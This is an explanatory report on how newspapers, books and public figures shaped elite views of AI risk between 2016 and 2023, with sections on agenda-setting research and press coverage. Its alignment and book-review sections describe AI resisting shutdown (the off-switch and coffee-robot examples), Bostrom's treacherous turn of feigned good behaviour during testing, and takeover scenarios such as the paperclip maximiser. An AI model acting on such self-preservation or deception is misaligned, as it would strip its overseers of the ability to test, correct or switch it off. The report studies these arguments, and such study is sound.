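# How podcasts, books and the press shaped elite views of AI risk, 2016 to 2023

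## What was the argument about AI risk, and how can we tell whether the media spread it?

The term "AI risk" covers the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from biased decisions today to human extinction. Between 2016 and 2023, one of the more extreme concerns, that advanced AI might escape human control, spread from a small research community to presidential briefings, parliamentary debates and international summits. Newspapers, popular books and long interview podcasts covered the idea during the same years. It is harder to say whether they caused it to spread, because officials were also watching the technology improve, meeting the heads of AI companies and hearing from well-funded campaigners.

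In this report, "elite" means politicians, officials and their advisers, senior editors, funders, and the highly educated public that all of these groups draw on.

### The alignment argument

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A simple example shows why this might be hard. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it chooses whatever actions make delivery most likely. It is about to knock over a child on the way, so its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Blocking the switch therefore makes delivery more likely, and a capable enough robot will work this out even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

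The fault lies in the goal, which left out nearly everything else the owner cares about. This hardly matters with today's household robots, since the owner can pick the robot up. The worry is about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field and could foresee an attempt to switch it off. If such a system successfully resisted correction on a large scale, it could cause an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

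The argument assumes that people cannot write down their goals completely and that the machine is capable enough to resist successfully. It does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious, though critics have often supposed it does. In 2016, for example, the US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines can become sentient.

A better objection is that a machine will not resist the switch unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took this up with a small mathematical model. (Russell was one of the four authors.) A robot has a plan worth some amount U to a human, and U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce the plan and let the human decide. Say the robot's estimate is a 60 percent chance that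 the plan is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once yields +2 on average. Waiting yields +6, because a human who judges correctly will veto the bad case. The general formula for the gain from waiting, given such a human, is

gain = min { E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) },

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and loses by it if the human sometimes errs.

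A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, so resistance to being switched off is not inevitable. But this result depends on the person being reasonably competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The question remains open among theorists. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model on the ground that the original lacked a full game-theoretic treatment.

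In 2016 the argument about AI risk concerned machines that did not exist. There were no accidents to report or victims to interview, which may be why the idea depended heavily on books, open letters and famous names to get into the news.

### The argument about present harms

Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost work. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) cite two cases that investigative journalists helped expose: the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Neither case involves a machine resisting its operators. Someone worried about COMPAS will ask for audits and a right of appeal, while someone worried about superintelligence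 will ask for research on control or limits on the most capable systems.

The two concerns overlap in places. A cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, for example, has a present-day alignment problem. But the two also compete for attention, and by 2023 they did so openly. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that attention should go to concrete, short-term risks. A study that counts "stories about AI risk" without separating the two concerns will therefore group together people who were arguing against each other.

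### Where the debate stood at the start of 2016

By January 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the alignment argument at book length, had reached technology leaders. That month the Future of Life Institute, then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico and afterwards published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, the signatories included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Russell, Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) listed thirteen outlets that had covered the letter, including the BBC, CNBC and *The Telegraph*. Four days after the letter came out, Musk promised $10 million for research along its lines, according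 to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

A second letter, in July 2015, asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. The press sometimes confused the two. In January 2016 ITIF (2016), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, gave its mocking annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who had won 27 percent of a public vote. Its president complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" spook policymakers. Blum wrote in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* that Musk and Hawking were counted among the alarmists because they had signed the July letter on weapons, but ITIF had listed the campaigners against killer robots as a separate nominee.

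Few governments had an AI policy when the White House announced a series of workshops in May 2016. In October it released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI, a Californian institute that works on alignment, quotes the relevant passages in its digest, *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The council did not expect human-level general AI for at least decades, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the sensible way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding some research on the longer term.

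The same digest shows that experts were already blaming the media. AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, told the White House that most of its field doubted the prospect of superintelligence that Bostrom's book had set out and prominent people from other disciplines had then reinforced in the popular press. AAAI's president had signed the January 2015 letter, however, so the two camps overlapped. A second professional body objected to coverage that featured "celebrity non-experts". Both bodies had a stake in the debate, and neither had measured the media's influence.

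### Agenda-setting and framing

Researchers distinguish agenda-setting, the media's effect on which issues people and governments think important, from the media's effect on what they think about those issues. For the classic study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on and compared the answers with the news those voters were getting. The correlation between an issue's prominence in major news items and its importance to voters was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". They also warned that their correlations did not prove that the media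 caused voters' priorities. Voters and editors could both have been reacting to the Vietnam War.

For AI, agenda-setting would mean that a minister who had never considered the subject now puts it on the list for the next meeting, whether or not the minister is alarmed.

Framing is describing an issue so that one problem, cause or remedy stands out. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) notes that the older, related field of agenda-setting moved towards framing as scholars turned from the prominence of issues to the prominence of particular attributes. Allaham and colleagues found that, in AI coverage between 2022 and 2024, right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones emphasised its social, economic and environmental harms. A reader of the right-leaning outlets might therefore want tougher policing and a reader of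 the left-leaning ones might want labour law, even though both would agree that AI is a pressing issue. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample probably under-represents the subscription press that officials read.

### Four kinds of evidence

Specialists agree that news coverage matters to politics but disagree about its causal role, as Sevenans (2017) points out in *One concept, many interpretations*. Four kinds of evidence bear on that role, and the White House report of 2016 is a convenient case for trying the first three.

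Timing is the weakest evidence of media influence. The 2015 letters made news and a government report discussed superintelligence the following year, but that sequence only suggests a connection. Researchers can get better evidence by tracking media coverage and political attention over long periods and testing whether coverage predicts attention, after allowing for politicians' tendency to keep talking about the same topics. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) reviews nineteen studies of the media's effect on political agendas, many of them of this type. Eight found considerable influence, four found some, and seven found little or none. The stronger effects were mostly on speeches and parliamentary debates, and seldom on policy with tangible consequences.

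Press coverage can also follow political action. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) cites a study of three American safety laws in which *The New York Times* followed the Senate's work instead of leading it. AI risk has had only a few peaks of attention, so a single outside event can explain both the headlines and the hearings. Timing is more useful for ruling out media influence, since coverage that appeared after an official changed position can't have caused the change.

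Reused wording in official texts is better evidence of the route an idea took. The 2016 report uses the phrase "intelligence explosion", discusses the open problems from a technical paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and cites a MIRI paper on the record of past AI predictions. Its drafters clearly knew some of the safety literature. But MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had both answered the White House's request for information that year, so the material may have reached the drafters directly rather than through journalists. Borrowed wording does not show agreement either, since this report raised the idea of superintelligence mainly to set it aside. The best evidence that an idea came through the media is a rare phrase or distinctive mistake that had previously appeared in only one broadcast or article.

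Officials' own testimony is more direct evidence of the reasons behind a decision, though people misjudge or misreport their reasons. When Barack Obama discussed superintelligence with *Wired* in 2016, he said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk". On its face, that is evidence of influence through conversation rather than reading.

Van Aelst and Walgrave surveyed members of parliament in Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, and almost two thirds agreed that the media decide which issues are important while politics has little impact. In Sweden about three quarters agreed. These answers suggest the media have far more power than the studies of timing had found. Politicians may exaggerate that power, because ordinary members have little influence over the agenda and can easily blame the media. A story that looks like a journalist's work may also have started as a leak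 from a minister. But counts of coverage and speeches miss cases where a politician drops an issue because no newspaper will cover it. Van Aelst and Walgrave suspect that surveys overstate the media's power and counts understate it.

Experiments are the strongest evidence of cause, because chance decides who sees what, or when. In an experiment reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to run stories on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. The stories led to some 13,000 extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the week, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. The random dates leave little doubt that the coverage influenced which subjects people discussed, at least among those who post on Twitter.

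News seems to change what people know more easily than what they think. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site. Each had between 3,200 and 4,300 participants, and the topics were crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Some participants read true news and others read false news. What they read had a large effect on their factual knowledge but roughly none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

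This may not apply directly to AI risk. Most adults have settled views on crime, but few had any on superintelligence in 2016, and an article exposes readers to much less material than a three-hour podcast or a book. The participants were also ordinary readers, so experiments on legislators are more relevant. Even those can show only that a message can influence officials under test conditions. To judge whether it influenced a particular government in 2023, we have to rely on the weaker kinds of evidence.

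### The rival explanations

Any claim that the media changed elite views has four competitors to beat.

The first is the technology's own progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let officials try a capable system for themselves. Someone who has watched it draft a passable speech may not need the press to explain that AI matters. This explains a rise in attention well, but it explains less well why some officials worried about extinction and others about jobs after using the same product.

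Obama's remark brings to mind a rival explanation, that private briefings shaped elite views of AI risk. Briefings leave few public traces, so they are easy to underrate. A dated record of a meeting held before the relevant coverage should count heavily against a media explanation.

The effect of funded advocacy is harder to separate from that of the media. Musk's $10 million went to research grants, but the Future of Life Institute, which administered the money, also organised the letters of January 2015 and March 2023 and designed both for the press to report. When campaigners pay for a message and newspapers report it, it makes sense to ask how much the coverage added.

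Science fiction had also long told of machines escaping human control, as the 2016 White House report noted. Films of that kind had been familiar for decades, so they cannot by themselves explain a change that came in 2023. They may explain why the idea needed so little introduction, and why many officials at first found it hard to take seriously.

These explanations can all apply to the same person. By the end of 2016 Musk had signed the letters, paid for research, made the headlines and, it seems, talked to the president. Anyone who credits the headlines has to explain what effect they had that the conversation alone would not have had.

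## What did newspapers and magazines say about AI before ChatGPT?

Between 2016 and the autumn of 2022, newspapers mostly covered AI as business news. Editors also printed warnings about existential risk, usually because someone famous had made them, but these were a very small share of AI coverage. Reporting on bias and other present harms grew and was a regular part of the coverage by 2020.

### Company news and optimism

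Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, took the longest view. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and pulled out the 8,000 or so paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed from a fixed list. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not say why, but the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where researchers had discussed the long-term future of AI. (Horvitz had helped to lead the panel behind that meeting.)

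*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found 2,485 articles mentioning AI in five papers between January 2009 and September 2018, more than half of them in the *Times*. Three graduate students coded a sample of 399. Business was the main topic of 35 percent, science and technology of 24 percent, and politics and policy of 12 percent. Almost two thirds of the articles cited someone from a company, while 29 percent cited a scientist. Risks came up almost as often as benefits, in 48 percent of articles compared with 53 percent. The most common risks were that the technology did not work well enough, would take jobs, and threatened privacy.

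*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. According to the study's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2018), nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best answer to the problem a company proposed to solve with it. Right-leaning outlets gave more space to economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones to discrimination and privacy.

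Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues later reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, they found a strong increase in volume and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen co-wrote the British study, so he is not a neutral judge of the literature, but the American counts support the same conclusion.

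*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) points out that several of the most comprehensive of these studies take their data mainly from *The New York Times*, while most people get their news from free websites. This limitation matters less for a question about elites, because officials and their advisers are more likely than most people to read the *Times*.

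### How rare was existential risk?

None of these studies counted articles about existential risk itself, so the best available figures are for slightly different categories. Fast and Horvitz looked for paragraphs about humans losing control of AI and found only 231 in thirty years of the *Times*. Even that count may be too high, because they accepted a label if just one of the three workers had applied it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Still, fear of losing control had more than tripled as a share of AI articles since the 1980s, and comments on the discussion site Reddit followed a similar trend between 2010 and 2015.

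A much larger count comes from Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They searched American news, wire and trade sources from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. They then looked for four ways of framing it:

| Frame | Uses, 2012 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| A race between countries or companies | 1,702 |
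| A world without work | 688 |
| An economic gold rush | 670 |
| Killer robots | 480 |

The search terms for "killer robots" included phrases about existential risk, such as "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", and phrases about warfare, such as "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war". Even with both topics combined, the category appeared only about four times per thousand articles. The figure for existential risk alone could be lower, because many of the 480 uses were about weapons, or higher, because a journalist can describe a superintelligence escaping control without using any of the search terms. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting.

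The killer-robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, then declined to become the rarest of the four by 2020. But *The New York Times* accounted for 121 of the 480 uses, the most of any outlet, and used this frame more often than the race frame. Its readers therefore probably encountered the idea of dangerous machines more often than one would expect from the overall count. Vox also covered existential risk regularly after launching its Future Perfect section in 2018.

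Counts like these give a front-page interview the same weight as a paragraph about a new phone. People remembered only a few stories, and those need to be examined individually.

### Obama in *Wired*, October 2016

In the same month as the White House report on AI, *Wired* published a long conversation between its guest editor Barack Obama, its editor Scott Dadich and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Obama distinguished specialised AI, already used in fields such as medicine and transport, from general AI, which would match people in every area. His science advisers had told him that general AI was still a fairly long way off. Ito thought it would take a dozen or two further breakthroughs, which people could watch for, and Obama joked that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord".

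The joke leaves out the hard part of the alignment argument, which is that a capable machine might foresee someone trying to unplug it. Obama came closer to that argument when he imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get nuclear codes and launch missiles. But he took the example as a warning about hacking, and had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile groups breaking into systems. He also talked at length about jobs and wages.

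Readers would have learned that AI deserved a president's attention and that superintelligence was not yet an urgent concern. The coverage may well have helped to interest people who follow policy in AI in general. It is poor evidence that the press influenced the White House, because Obama's staff had been running workshops on AI since the spring and their own report expressed much the same view.

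### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg, July 2017

The following July, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He wanted regulation in place before anything went badly wrong, and complained that people would not react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who had been trying to cut regulation, questioned regulating something before anyone understood it. Musk replied that a regulator's first task would be to learn about AI.

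Musk did give the governors an example of a harmless-sounding goal with a terrible result. A program told to maximise the value of a share portfolio might invest in defence companies and then start a war. This illustrates the alignment argument, but headlines favoured his remark about robots killing people in the street.

About a week later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was asked about such warnings during a live video from his garden. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". The press covered the exchange as a quarrel between two billionaires. Readers learned that important people disagreed about AI, but not what they disagreed about, because neither man gave a reason they could check.

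Some of the reporting that summer was wrong. Researchers at Facebook had trained chatbots to bargain with one another over small items. The training did not reward the bots for using proper English, so they drifted into a repetitive shorthand, and the researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could talk to people. Several outlets reported instead that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. The next year, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The Guardian* that coverage of AI was "sensationalised crap". Nielsen quotes the remark as typical of what computer scientists say in private.

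Musk became the person most associated with the subject. Imbrie and colleagues found that articles using the killer-robots frame mentioned him more than anyone else, and he appeared in 12 percent of the British articles in the Oxford study. His speech does not seem to have changed the frame's long-term decline. The frame became somewhat more common in 2017, but Imbrie and colleagues suggest this was because of *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released that November. The decline then resumed.

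### How British institutions judged the coverage in 2018

A House of Lords committee on AI, appointed in 2017, published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018. It wrote that popular culture's picture of AI was "light-years away from the often more complex and mundane reality". Witnesses who worked in the field had told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had made the public too negative about AI. The committee accepted only part of this, because it thought media coverage was extensive, important and only occasionally sensationalist. It advised the government to build public trust and explain the risks, rather than interfere with reporting or promote a wholly positive view of AI.

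The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, from the same year, was more critical. The society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had held four workshops with a Cambridge research centre for more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. The participants concluded that popular portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West tended to be either wildly optimistic or melodramatically gloomy, and focused too much on machines with human bodies. One speaker had analysed the subtitles of more than 100,000 films and found that loss of control was a recurring theme in those about AI. The participants worried that exaggerated hopes and fears could distort research funding and regulation, as some thought had happened with genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They recommended a wider range of stories and more public discussion, but did not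 think that anyone could or should control what people said about AI.

This seems to conflict with the Oxford study, which found in the same year that newspapers wrote mostly about products, but the two drew on different material. The Royal Society's workshops discussed novels and films as well as news, and relied on what experts had noticed, while the Oxford researchers counted articles. Experts are likely to remember a picture of the Terminator better than a dozen reports on smart speakers. The workshops also criticised exaggerated optimism, which is consistent with the Oxford study.

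The Oxford researchers also argued that when newspapers present AI as a matter for private companies, readers are less likely to see what governments could do about it.

### The rise of reporting on bias

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published "Machine Bias", its investigation of the COMPAS software. The reporters obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. The software had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend.

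The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with that score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Researchers soon showed that both sides could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

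false alarms = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of the people the software flags reoffend, and the software flags 70 percent of those who reoffend. If half of one group reoffends, the software wrongly flags 47 percent of the members who don't. If 40 percent of the other group reoffends, it wrongly flags 31 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment to an imperfect score can make all three measures equal across the groups. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, a problem that computer scientists studied for years after a journalist's investigation raised it.

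In February 2018 *The New York Times* reported on a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. That October, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's CVs. In June 2020 the *Times* reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

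By December 2020 Gebru was co-leading an AI ethics team at Google. She and several co-authors had written a paper warning that large language models, the kind of system that would later power ChatGPT, use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the internet, and produce fluent text that people can mistake for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. The dispute made news around the world and probably introduced many readers to language models. It also raised doubts about whether a company could be trusted to investigate its own products.

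The content analyses show the change. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018, although most of these only raised a general worry in the headline or the last paragraph. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021. They searched for words linked to four "data risks". Bias came up in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and disinformation in 279. They did not search for existential risk, so the results can't show whether bias had overtaken it in coverage.

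In their count, articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and 69 percent of such articles across the whole period mentioned bias or discrimination. An official who turned to these outlets to learn what to do about AI would have read about unfair algorithms again and again.

Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, combined a computer analysis of 5,423 articles with a close reading of 400, because a word search cannot distinguish a serious investigation from a passing mention. He found that data risks were clearly present in the British and American press, but that articles varied greatly in how well they helped readers understand the risks. He also observed that these risks had not yet become prominent in election campaigns.

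### Did the press merely repeat what the industry said?

The complaint describes most of the coverage well. The British and American studies both found that company sources outnumbered all others, and Nielsen cites a Canadian team that found "very few critical voices" in their country's established media. Reporters also consulted a narrow group of academics. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) looked at which AI researchers had appeared in the British and American press over three decades. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, it found that the ten most cited took up 70 percent of the space and that only 6 percent of the researchers were women.

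Some of the numbers exaggerate the problem, however. An article prompted by a product launch may still be sceptical of the product. News databases also contain companies' press releases, and about a quarter of the framed passages that Imbrie and colleagues found came from the press-release distributors PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. The press-release problem doesn't affect the British study, which covered only mainstream news outlets.

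The investigations of bias are a more serious objection to this complaint. Reporters and academics discovered that some companies' software treated black defendants or female applicants unfairly. The companies had not announced this, and they sometimes resisted the investigations. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) traces the idea of "algorithmic accountability" to investigations in the news media, and notes that a widely used database of AI incidents draws many of its entries from newspapers. So the complaint fits daily coverage but not some of the most important stories.

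This kind of journalism did little to advance the argument about existential risk, because reporters had no court records to check. *Robots vs algorithms* (2022), a study from the French university Sciences Po, makes a similar distinction in its subtitle between "prophecy" and "critique". Chuan and colleagues found that newspapers described misuse, job losses and privacy more specifically than any of AI's benefits, but were vague about threats to human existence.

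### The engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, June 2022

In June 2022 *The Washington Post* published an article by Nitasha Tiku about Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. He had been testing whether LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, would produce hate speech. After months of conversation he decided it was a person. He published a transcript in which LaMDA described "a very deep fear of being turned off" and compared it to death. Google said its experts had reviewed his claims and found the evidence did not support them. The company put him on leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

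Most researchers who commented thought Lemoine was mistaken. LaMDA had learned to continue conversations plausibly from an enormous quantity of human writing, which includes plenty of stories about machines that do not want to die. A system trained this way is likely to give a moving answer when someone asks whether it is afraid. Gebru and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell wrote in the *Post* that they had warned Google that people would mistake fluent text for evidence of a mind.

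The story gave the public its first good look at how convincing these systems had become, five months before ChatGPT came out. It also linked turning off an AI with the AI's feelings. LaMDA talked about fear but did nothing to prevent anyone from turning it off, whereas the coffee robot would resist being turned off without feeling anything. Readers who concluded that AI would be dangerous only if it became conscious would have had good reason to stop worrying once the experts said that LaMDA was not conscious.

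Ryazanov and colleagues measured coverage on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites during the six months before ChatGPT came out. They found an average of 132 articles about AI a month in total, though this figure may be too low because they used Google's search engine, which may favour recent pages. In 3.2 percent of the sentences about AI, the writer described it as thinking, knowing or speaking, a slightly higher share than in the six months after ChatGPT's release. About 38 percent of the articles contained language about danger, but two readers who checked 200 of the sentences with such language judged that AI was the source of the danger in only about a third.

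## How did popular books carry the alignment argument to educated readers?

Before ChatGPT, newspapers often reported that famous people feared AI but seldom explained why. From 2014, a few authors explained the reasoning in books for readers without computer science training. Books also gave authors more control over how their arguments were presented. Stuart Russell once told a private meeting, "strictly off the record", that superintelligence might arrive in his children's lifetime. According to Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks less than two hours later, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

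### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book centres on two claims he had already published in a philosophy journal. One is the "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be enormously skilled in this sense and only count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. Bostrom argues that the machine might understand exactly what people think of its goal and still have no reason to change it. This is his answer to the common objection that a machine clever enough to outwit us would also see that such a goal is silly.

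Bostrom called his other claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, such as continuing to exist and acquiring money, computing power or raw material, help with almost any final goal, so very different machines are likely to pursue them. In his best-known illustration, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over the planet, and eventually uses the atoms in human bodies, to make more paperclips rather than out of hostility toward people.

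In the book, Bostrom also argued that testing might miss the danger. While a machine is weak, good behaviour is the surest way to get its makers to release it. A machine with bad goals may therefore act just like one with good goals until its makers can no longer intervene. He called this the treacherous turn.

Taken strictly, the orthogonality thesis means only that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible. To show that something like it is likely, Bostrom also needs the claim that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than human values are. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) identifies another assumption, that someone could give a machine final goals so stable and overwhelming that nothing else would move it. Chatbots trained on human writing do not obviously have such goals. People who accept Bostrom's logic can still disagree about whether it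 applies to the systems that companies build.

### Tegmark's *Life 3.0*

The *Telegraph*'s reviewer called *Superintelligence* "a hard read". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story instead, in which a secretive team builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus earns its first money doing small online jobs, then makes hit films, founds companies and runs news channels, until the team controls the world's politics without violence. Later chapters describe a dozen futures, including some in which people live contentedly under a machine's protection and others in which machines replace them.

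The opening story of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* helped readers picture a takeover without robots in the street. The AI in the story, Prometheus, does what its owners want, so the danger is that a few people gain too much power. Tegmark came to the alignment argument afterwards, when he asked how Prometheus might break free. He also explained that a machine needs no feelings to have a goal in the relevant sense, and gave the example of a heat-seeking missile.

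Critics on the left distrusted this whole account. In *Prometheus Wired*, an essay for *New Left Review*, Impett connected it to Tegmark's earlier theory that physical reality is mathematical. He recalled the computer scientist Alan Blackwell's observation that one way to bring computers and people closer together is to make people more like machines.

### Russell's *Human Compatible* and the Reith Lectures

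Stuart Russell had co-written the standard university textbook on AI, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared the field to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved because his food turned to gold too. Russell argued that an incomplete objective can do more damage when the machine pursuing it is more capable.

Russell began with examples that readers already knew. Social media companies had told their software to maximise clicks, and he argued that it had learned to make users' tastes more extreme because extreme users are more predictable. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander contrasted Bostrom's "unabashedly" weird book with Russell's "bizarrely normal, respectable" one, and could imagine his mother nodding along to Russell's. He thought the book worked partly because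 the press had already alarmed people about deepfakes and biased algorithms, so Russell needed only to mention them. Alexander considered much of that alarm exaggerated, and cited studies that found YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers. If he was right, reporting on present harms, some of it based on weak evidence, helped to persuade readers of the argument about existential risk.

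In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, Russell also answered colleagues who had dismissed the problem. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison was planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program smart enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agreed that it might understand, but said the trouble would not count against the program's plan unless someone had included avoiding it in the objective.

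Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) quotes a related objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that the story needs engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and a machine that can rearrange atoms but misunderstands a simple request. Russell's answer to Brooks addresses the machine's supposed stupidity but does less to explain why the engineers would skip the tests. The arguments about competition between companies and Bostrom's treacherous turn address that question.

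Reviewers in different kinds of publications took Russell's book seriously. Vernon recommended it to readers of the *Church Times* in *AI and forgetting being human*. In *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie praised Russell's chapter on the misuse of AI but found his account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". He was also not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would arrive.

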